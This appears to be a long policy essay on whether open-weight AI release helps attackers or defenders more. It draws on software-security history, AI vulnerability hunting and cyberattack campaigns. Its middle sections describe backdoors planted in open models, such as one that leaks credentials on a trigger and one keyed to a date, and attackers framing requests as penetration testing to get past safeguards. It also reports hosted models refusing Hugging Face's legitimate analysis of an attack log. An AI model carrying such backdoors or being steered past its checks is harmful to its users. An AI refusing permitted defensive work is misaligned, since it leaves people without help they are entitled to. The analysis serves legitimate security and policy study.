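OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. In March 2012, its developers released a version with a feature called the heartbeat, which checks whether a connection is still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. The programmer forgot to compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The colleague who reviewed the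 change also missed the mistake.

Anyone could have read the faulty lines in OpenSSL's code, but nobody reported them for about two years. In April 2014, a Google engineer and the security company Codenomicon separately found the flaw, which became known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Thousands of companies relied on its code, and each could assume that someone else was checking it.

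OpenSSL's developers published a fix on the day they announced the flaw, but users were slower to install it. Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, found that 11 percent of popular encrypted websites were still vulnerable two days later and about 3 percent after two months. They also wrote to some of the operators who had not installed the fix, and those operators were nearly 50 percent more likely to install it than a control group.

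Supporters of open code have a better example in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz for about two years and became one of its maintainers, who run the project and approve changes. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden function that would have let its creator run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was not involved in the project, exposed it about five weeks later, before it reached most stable versions of Linux.

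Freund could trace the backdoor because he could examine the code without anyone's permission. He started looking because he had noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual, not because he had found something while reading through the code. If the backdoor had been faster, he might never have looked. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in binary test files, which people can't easily read, and had left a crucial part of it out of the public repository.

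Research on reviewer numbers doesn't support a simple version of Raymond's law. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. However, they counted people who edited a file, and editors can add mistakes as well as find them. Files that many people edit may also be riskier for other reasons.

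Meneely and other colleagues later counted actual reviewers, using about 159,000 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after accounting for file size. Files were less likely to contain them if the reviewers had worked on security fixes before. Project leaders may assign more reviewers to code they already consider risky, so the study doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm. But it does suggest that reviewers' experience with security matters more than how many of them there are.

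Review still helps. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects and estimated that components with little participation in reviews had up to five additional defects after release. But reviewers also miss a lot. When Edmundson and colleagues (2013) paid 30 developers to check a small web application for known flaws, none found them all.

There is less evidence on whether people report the flaws they find, because someone who quietly sells or exploits a flaw has no reason to leave a record.

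### What carries over to weights

Anyone can look at published weights, but Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* notes that they are far less transparent than ordinary software, which engineers can reverse-engineer. In that respect, weights are more like the test files where Jia Tan hid the backdoor than the code Freund could read.

Flaws in a model are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a check on the message's length. If a model explains how to make a poison whenever someone asks in verse, no single line of code or number in the weights is wrong. The developer has to retrain the model, test whether the new version still answers such requests, and check that the retraining hasn't damaged anything else.

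Then people have to switch to the new version. Attackers won't give up a version that helps them, but a company using a model that writes insecure code or contains a backdoor is harmed by the flaw and wants it fixed. Raymond's law can therefore work reasonably well for flaws that hurt the model's own users, but it works badly for the dangerous capabilities a red zone covers.

### Backdoors that inspection missed

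In 2026, several research groups tested how well people can detect tampering in open models. The results were discouraging, even for flaws that users would want fixed.

The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented processor. Help Net Security reports that when the researchers ran the model in a popular coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials after receiving the signal that triggers the backdoor. The researchers warned that almost none of the security tools companies use today would detect this.

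Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm put a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In one controlled experiment, they changed about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. In another, they confined the backdoor to the memory of a recent Qwen model.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes how the researchers created a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small units within the model). The model then behaved normally in standard safety tests until the trigger appeared, which in one example was a change of date. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

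Ordinary testing misses these backdoors because testers don't know the trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Testing can show what the model does in the situations someone has tried, but not whether anyone has tampered with it.

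Comparing the file with the original works much better. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious changes in a model's weights when asked to look for them, but that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while an implanted backdoor tends to change a few a lot. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one its developer published. This protects against tampering by someone who reposts the model, but not against a backdoor that the developer put there or that came from training on data an attacker had poisoned.

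As with the code that contained Heartbleed, the readable parts of a model can go largely unreviewed even though anyone can inspect them. Many model packages include a chat template, a short piece of code that formats a conversation before the model processes it. An attacker can hide instructions there, though anyone who opens the template can see them. But users don't treat templates as code that matters for security, according to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*. In January 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 compressed models, many of them reposted by third parties, and people took high download counts as a sign that a model was safe.

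### Safety research that needs the weights

Outsiders with the weights can also discover things that they couldn't learn by sending questions to a hosted model. Microsoft's work on backdoors is a good example because it led to a possible defence. In February 2026, the company announced a scanner for open-weight models, which The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The scanner uses three discoveries:

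- Models with a backdoor tend to memorise the data that created it, so a tester can often get them to reproduce parts of it, including the trigger.
- When the trigger appears, the model's internal activity shows a distinctive pattern and its answers become much less varied.
- Approximate versions of the trigger often work as well, so a tester doesn't have to guess it exactly.

The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. This avoids searching all 10^15 combinations. Microsoft says the scanner produces few false alarms and works without retraining the model or prior knowledge of the backdoor. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and it may miss others. It can't scan a proprietary model without the model's files.

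Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced this effect in an open-weight Qwen model using bad medical advice, and compared the model's internal activity before and after. They found a pattern associated with the harmful answers, and removing it greatly reduced those answers. Removing the same pattern also reduced harmful answers in versions fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice, which suggests that the harmful answers had a common cause inside the model.

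Open weights also let Black and colleagues show that retraining could restore a little of what Evo 2's developers had left out. If the Arc Institute had kept the weights private, outsiders would have had to rely on its own account of how well the filter worked.

A developer can do such research on its own closed models. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that they had found internal features in GPT-4o that controlled a similar spread of harmful behaviour. Open weights let people who don't work for the developer make such discoveries too, and let anyone else repeat the experiments. Most of this work used small or medium-sized models that would fall outside a red zone. It is harder for outsiders to check whether the results hold for the most capable models, and that would remain true under a red zone.

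### AI models as reviewers

Raymond wrote about human reviewers, whose time is scarce, but AI models can now read far more code than people can. Google's Big Sleep agent found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. By February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting.

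Two months later, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within a month or so. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

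Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it depends on other people to repair. It publishes running totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The last row follows from the two above it.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
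|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws, before human review | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Between May and November, maintainers received six or seven new reports for every flaw they patched. Some of the delay is normal, because developers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. The patch count may also be too low, because Anthropic doesn't always hear about a patch. Even when a flaw is patched in the code, users may not have installed the patch.

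Most of the 37,966 possible flaws have had no independent check. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. The firms prioritized the most serious findings, so the unreviewed ones could be less reliable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2 percent includes duplicates, as well as bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code.

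Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, interprets Anthropic's data much more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger that accompanies the dashboard, 15 more than in September. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

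The 217 is probably too low as a count of fixes. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, and Garrity himself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs) to Anthropic. Projects usually publish these entries once they have a fix. But Garrity is right that outsiders can't easily reconcile the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same complaint in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He welcomed the discoveries but found the data odd, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

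Even by Anthropic's figures, there is a large gap between finding flaws and fixing them. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to judge each report and approve each repair. Someone also needs time to make each fix, even if it is obvious to them, as Raymond assumed it would be.

### The maintainers' side

Curl is a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In January 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, decided to stop paying people for finding security flaws, because the payments were attracting worthless AI-written reports. Curl had received 20 submissions since the start of the year, and none described an actual vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026).

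The worthless reports largely disappeared within months, but then many more accurate ones arrived. By April, curl was getting about one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* reports that about 15 percent described real vulnerabilities and another 30 percent described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

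Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. In a talk that October, Stenberg said that each one takes hours or days to assess, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Some of his team give up evenings and weekends for this work. They can't just ignore reports written with AI, because some describe real vulnerabilities that would leave curl's users exposed. Stenberg (2026) explained this in *ignore the slop* to people who had told him to ignore such reports.

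Many of the new reviewers also find the same flaws. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, maintainers say that different people can report an identical flaw several days in a row. This duplication is the weakness in the formula for independent reviewers, because a hundred people who run similar models on the same code may amount to only a few independent reviews, and the maintainers still have to read all hundred reports.

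In May, Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team accepted one, as low severity, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026). Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos may have had few easy flaws left to find.

In November, curl got another 45 reports in a single email from OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. Anthropic launched the service because its human reviewers couldn't keep up, and maintainers have to check the findings themselves. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, wrote that Anthropic's analysis rated one of the 45 reported flaws as medium severity and the others as low. He had assessed 34 of them when Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers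 Few Fixes*, reported his results: 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were low-severity vulnerabilities, and 9 were still undecided.

Of the 25 decided cases, 6 were vulnerabilities, or 24 percent, compared with Anthropic's figure of 94.2 percent. The two figures measure different things. Outside firms had not checked the curl reports first, curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, and some of the other 19 cases may be real bugs that don't endanger anyone. Still, a maintainer who reads Anthropic's figure could expect far more useful reports than curl received.

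Organisations with paid staff cope better. Anthropic says that companies patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, a tool that uses one of its publicly available models. This was partly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Serious flaws that Mythos found in open-source projects took two weeks to patch on average, as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

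Anthropic has since put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, some of it for patching, TNW (2026) reported. Credits may help maintainers use AI to write patches, but a person still has to approve each patch. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that he most needed paying customers, so that he could pay people to work on curl.

Mythos could examine curl because curl's code is open, but Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos private. Its results therefore support publishing source code more than publishing model weights. Open-weight models can do similar work, as Z.ai says its GLM models have done, and maintainers can use them without joining anyone's programme. But most of the evidence suggests that open-source projects now lack people to fix flaws more than they lack tools to find them.

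### Outside review without publishing the weights

If reviewers' skill matters more than their number, a developer could invite some skilled reviewers without releasing the weights. The developer can then fix the flaws they find for every user at once, as xAI and Google could with the jailbreaks that Far.ai found.

How much reviewers can find depends on the access they get. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit takes more than sending a model questions and reading its answers. Auditors who can examine and fine-tune the weights can search for failures more efficiently and find abilities that normally stay hidden. They also need documents about the training data and the developer's own tests. A developer could provide all of this on its own premises or through a secure connection, without handing over a copy of the model.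 With such access, an auditor could run something like Microsoft's scanner on a closed model. Concordia AI had much less access when it tested DeepSeek's model through the company's API.

Researchers who test models without a company's invitation also need protection. Jailbreaking a hosted model can break its terms of service, so someone who does it to report a problem may lose their account or face legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. It also proposes protecting them from account suspension, with independent bodies helping to decide who counts as a genuine researcher.

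A change in the law may not be enough to protect independent reviewers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on getting round digital locks, partly because the main obstacles came from companies' terms of service and control of accounts. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate if those evaluators test responsibly and publish what they find.

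Fixing one company's model may leave the same flaw in its competitors' models. A follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes standard reports and a shared system for sending them to every developer whose models might be affected. Curl's experience suggests that such a system could soon have a backlog like Glasswing's if jailbreaks are easy to generate and hard to assess. It would therefore need paid staff to check and combine reports before sending them on.

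The main weakness of invited review is that the developer controls it. A company can choose friendly auditors, give them too little time or keep the results private. Mandatory audits would help if a regulator chose the auditor and received the full findings. Settling the contract terms before the review would also help, as DeepSeek did when it agreed that it could not change Concordia AI's conclusions.

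When Anthropic finds a software flaw, it publishes a hash in its ledger. The hash is a long code computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Auditors could do the same with flaws in hosted models. The public could then check that a finding existed on a certain date and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether it was correct or whether the developer had withheld others.

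Two advantages of open weights are harder to replace. People can review the model without being invited, and they can look inside it without the developer's help. Freund was a database developer investigating slow logins, and no regulator would have thought to put him on a list of approved auditors for xz. Safe harbours for hosted models would protect people like him when they test a model's answers, but wouldn't let them examine its internals on their own.

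Open weights also let outsiders repeat an experiment years later. A developer can change or retire a hosted model, and then nobody outside the company can check what an auditor reported. Developers could largely solve this by leaving a copy of each retired model with a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, as long as that body could protect the weights from theft.

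## Whether open release helps attackers or defenders more

Open release makes a model available both to people looking for its flaws and to people who want to attack someone with it. Attackers and defenders already had other tools, so which side benefits more depends on how much the model adds to what each could already do.

### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for answering it. They tried the steps on one threat, the use of AI to search for software flaws automatically:

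1. **Describe the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or governments might use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. **Assess the risk without open models.** Attackers already had programs for this, including fuzzers, which feed unusual inputs to a piece of software until it fails. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same programs first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
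4. **Look for evidence that open models add risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a hosted model could reliably tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Google was already using language models to analyse malware, and defenders can see far more of their own systems than attackers can.
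6. **State the assumptions.** Here, they were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low at the time. Their method doesn't always favour release, though, and they reached a different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models made them much easier to produce, ran on an ordinary laptop and had already harmed people.

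Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the seven incomplete, including the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues. An incomplete study can still be right, but by itself it shows neither that open models add risk nor that they are safe. Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer the six steps as a rule for deciding what to publish, because the steps don't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

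### The US government's report of 2024

In a policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani and others had already recommended thinking in terms of marginal risk. They repeated the advice to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that was preparing a report on open weights for President Biden. Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also told the agency to consider marginal risk. They could all agree on this because measuring risk this way doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

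NTIA published its report in July 2024. NTIA's *Background* counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from a similar closed model, the risk from older technology or weaker AI, and the risk from open models that people can already download. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, set a threshold for each risk, and consider intervening when a risk crossed its threshold.

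The agency recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for withholding a model may appear only after its release. It proposed watching closed models for early warnings, because they usually gain an ability before open models do. It called this lag the "policymaking runway", and the lag has since become shorter on cyber tasks.

The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. This capacity had not obviously improved by late 2026, and by then the federal testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

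According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with closed models and existing tools. Even a good comparison made at release can become outdated because people keep fine-tuning the model, so the framework proposes explicit triggers for further evaluation.

### An example with numbers

Suppose 1,000 attackers each try to break into a computer system. With old tools, 1 percent succeed, and with a new AI model, 3 percent do. If the developer hosts the model, its safeguards block 90 percent of the attackers, who use their old tools instead. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can use the new model, but defenders can use it too.

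| Release | Calculation | Successful attacks | Compared with hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 900 × 1% + 100 × 3% | 12 | |
| Open, no gain for defenders | 1,000 × 3% | 30 | 18 more |
| Open, defenders halve the success rate | 1,000 × 1.5% | 15 | 3 more |
| Open, defenders cut it by two thirds | 1,000 × 1% | 10 | 2 fewer |

Whether release does harm or good here depends on how much the defenders gain. The break-even point is a cut of 60 percent, which would bring the 30 successes down to 12. More generally, let p be the success rate with old tools, q the rate with the new model, h the share of attackers that the hosted model turns away, and d the share of successes that defenders prevent thanks to the release. Release reduces the number of successful attacks if

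d > h(1 − p/q)

If the new model is far better than the old tools, p/q is close to zero and d has to be larger than h. In other words, the better a developer's safeguards work, the more defenders must gain from release to make up for the loss of those safeguards.

The answer also changes with the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Successes if hosted | Successes if open, before defenders gain | Cut needed to break even |
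|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 | 60% |
| Hosted model turns away only half the attackers | 20 | 30 | 33% |
| Attackers with the new model can each try twice | 15 | 60 | 75% |
| Hosting already lets defenders prevent a quarter of successes | 9 | 30 | 70% |

Defenders also need time to put a released model to use. Suppose 1,000 attackers try every month, and defenders gain nothing from the release in the first month but cut the success rate by two thirds from then on. Release causes 18 extra successes in the first month and prevents 2 in each later month, so it takes another nine months to offset those 18. Giving defenders the model a month early could avoid them, which is the reasoning behind delays like Z.ai's.

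### What attackers have done with open models

By the autumn of 2026, researchers knew of attackers using open models in this way. At the end of October, the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, its name for a China-linked hacking group. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies.

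Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source program that lets AI models plan a break-in, run commands and share findings. It relied mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator stepped in at decision points.

AI mainly made the attackers faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person hacking by hand typically runs up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could run more than 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The techniques were familiar. For example, the agents got into a Greek government body using keys from a 2022 file that the operator had given them, and the victim had probably not changed the keys since. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists CrowdStrike's advice, much of which is equally familiar, such as replacing exposed keys and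 installing patches.

It is less clear how many attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations, but told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

Another attacker was much less successful. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found someone using DeepSeek to choose targets and start attacks without human intervention. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports 460 targets but only three compromised systems. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed impact to the attacker's manual work. We don't know how many attacks in either campaign would have succeeded with older tools, so we can't use these campaigns to estimate p and q.

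The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said in August that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups might have expanded anyway, but if AI caused the increase, defenders need a larger gain to break even, as in the example where attackers try twice.

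None of this proves that the attacks depended on published weights. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, which the attackers may have used. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that Vapor Panda may have saved money by running models itself. The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated the ARTEX installations it had analysed. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the FBI's explanation that these models were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing (authorised attacks to test security).

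Attackers may not have needed to remove any safeguards, and DeepSeek might have stopped some of them by monitoring its own service better. However, anyone it blocked could have downloaded the weights instead, which is the marginal risk of open release in this case.

Hosted models turn away some attackers but not all. TeamT5's chief analyst said that Western models have much stricter guardrails that take a lot more effort to get round. But his firm also found a group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, and another security firm found a seller of hacking software getting help from ChatGPT. ARTEX can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Amazon's researchers found attackers stealing other people's access keys to use AI at the owners' expense. Nobody has published a reliable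 figure for h, and the 90 percent in the example may overstate the protection that hosted models provide.

Cost deters some attackers from using open models. As of August, the researchers NDTV cites had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3. It was more powerful than DeepSeek's models, but they thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. That protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

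The case of ARTEX shows that withdrawing code after release achieves little. Its developer took the code off GitHub on 8 October because of reports of abuse, but Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later. Copies and a commercial version were still spreading in November.

### What defenders have done with them

Hugging Face's response to a break-in in July 2026 is the best-documented case of an open model helping a defender. An AI agent had got into part of the company's systems and taken thousands of actions. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events.

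Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

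GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand an attack that had already succeeded, which may have reduced the damage. The example above counts only successful attacks, so it leaves out this benefit. OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days after Hugging Face's post that the attacker was OpenAI's closed models, so the attacker had gained nothing from open weights.

Hugging Face concluded from the episode that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

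The other evidence that open release helps defenders is weaker. David Sacks claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but one person's post is weak evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in a reply to Amodei, argues that open models remain important for authorised security testing and that limits on access won't stop sophisticated attackers. The second point is plausible for a group like Vapor Panda, which had been breaking into government systems since 2021 without any use of AI that CrowdStrike could detect. But limits might stop less skilled people, and the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks.

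Mozilla and the other partners in Project Glasswing made the largest known defensive gains using a closed model. Such gains reduce the number of successful attacks even when models stay closed, so open release has to achieve more to be worthwhile. But restricted access only helps the organisations that get it and the people who use their software. A small company outside the programme gets more from an open model, if it has the staff and hardware to use it.

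Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. This was true for Mozilla but not for Hugging Face in July.

The public record probably undercounts defensive uses of open models. Security companies publish reports on attacks, but nobody writes one when a hospital's technician uses an open model to find a weak password and changes it. The record also omits attacks that nobody has detected, so counting published cases can't show which side has gained more. For cyberattacks, the evidence shows that attackers now benefit from open models and defenders sometimes do, but not which side benefits more. The July letter shared by Nvidia was too confident that broad access favours defenders.

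### Software patches and vaccines

Being able to repair software quickly gives defenders a clear advantage. Once developers understand a flaw, they can often write a patch in days and send it over the internet to every user at almost no cost. The same patch works on every copy of the affected version.

Attackers also move quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) studied attacks on flaws with published, working exploit code and found that 88 percent of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's publication. The percentage is of attacks rather than flaws, many of which attackers ignore. Still, a company that installs patches once a month will often be too late.

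AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, CrowdStrike's researchers say that frontier models are probably increasing the number of disclosed flaws while defenders get less and less time to patch them. Defenders can still beat attackers if they automate installing patches as well as finding flaws. Old medical devices and factory controllers are harder to protect because their owners may not be able to update them without shutting them down.

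Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to reach people than a software patch does. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, after trials involving tens of thousands of people. By the end of 2021, roughly half the world's population was fully vaccinated. AI could speed up vaccine design, but that was already the quickest step. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time, and millions of people died in the meantime.

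Amodei's worry about biology depends both on how easily someone could attack and on how slowly everyone else could respond. In his post for Anthropic, he wrote that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence is slow.

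The best reply is that language models may add little to an attacker's abilities. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They cited two studies from 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. More importantly, they suggested that information may not be the main barrier, since someone who knows the steps still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Most of the novices in the later trial failed even with AI, which is consistent with this.

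If materials and equipment are the real barrier, governments can protect people by controlling them. NTIA suggested restricting physical materials where open models could help people make dangerous objects, much as Howard suggested securing DNA printers. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could require all of them to do so. Government policy therefore helps determine whether the materials are "widely available", as Amodei fears.

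This is a good reply to the claim that current models make biological attacks easy, but it is weaker against future models, which might supply some of the missing skill by diagnosing failed experiments or directing laboratory equipment. A trial with novices is also weak evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist who is stuck on only one difficult step. Controls on materials have to work in every country that sells the materials, since a buyer can order from the least careful supplier.

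The reply also doesn't address Amodei's point about slow defence. Controlling materials makes an attack less likely, but if one succeeds, people still need a vaccine or some other protection. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation could slow an airborne virus before anyone has identified it, but someone has to pay for them in advance.

In the formula, a slow response means d is close to zero for at least the first several months. During that time, open release can at best leave the number of successful biological attacks unchanged, which happens if the model gives attackers no uplift (q equals p) or if hosted models turn nobody away. Any real uplift makes release harmful by this measure, however useful the model may later be to vaccine researchers. With software, even a large uplift for attackers might be acceptable if defenders gained enough and installed their patches in time.

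The formula also counts every successful attack equally. A computer break-in usually harms one organisation and its customers, although an attack on widely used software can reach thousands. An engineered virus could spread worldwide. So even a little help to attackers in biology could do more harm than a lot of help in software.

Amodei is therefore probably right that biology favours attackers once they have a working weapon, but nobody has shown that AI gives them one. He says testing should settle the matter. Tests of uplift can measure how much a model helps with the steps that lead to a weapon, but they can't speed up the response to an attack. A developer with equally weak evidence of danger in biology and software therefore has more reason to withhold a model because of the biological risk, at least until governments control the materials needed for biological weapons.

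## Whether a line holds when other developers and countries release

A developer that withholds a dangerous model protects people only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. Suppose five developers reach the same dangerous ability in January, May, July, August and September. If the first keeps its weights private and the others publish, the public gets the ability in May, four months later than it otherwise would. If the second also withholds its weights, the delay grows by two months. The third and fourth would each add another month by doing the same, and the public never gets the ability only if all five withhold.

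A line is less likely to hold as the number of developers grows. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of holding back and they decide independently, all five will hold back 59 percent of the time, but all twenty would do so only 12 percent of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, though. A law can restrain several developers at once, and one company's release gives the others a reason to publish, because their own releases would then add little risk.

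### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, American government testers placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, and in July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6. The article describes Opus 4.6 as about six months older, but Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in June, so the gap was closer to four months.

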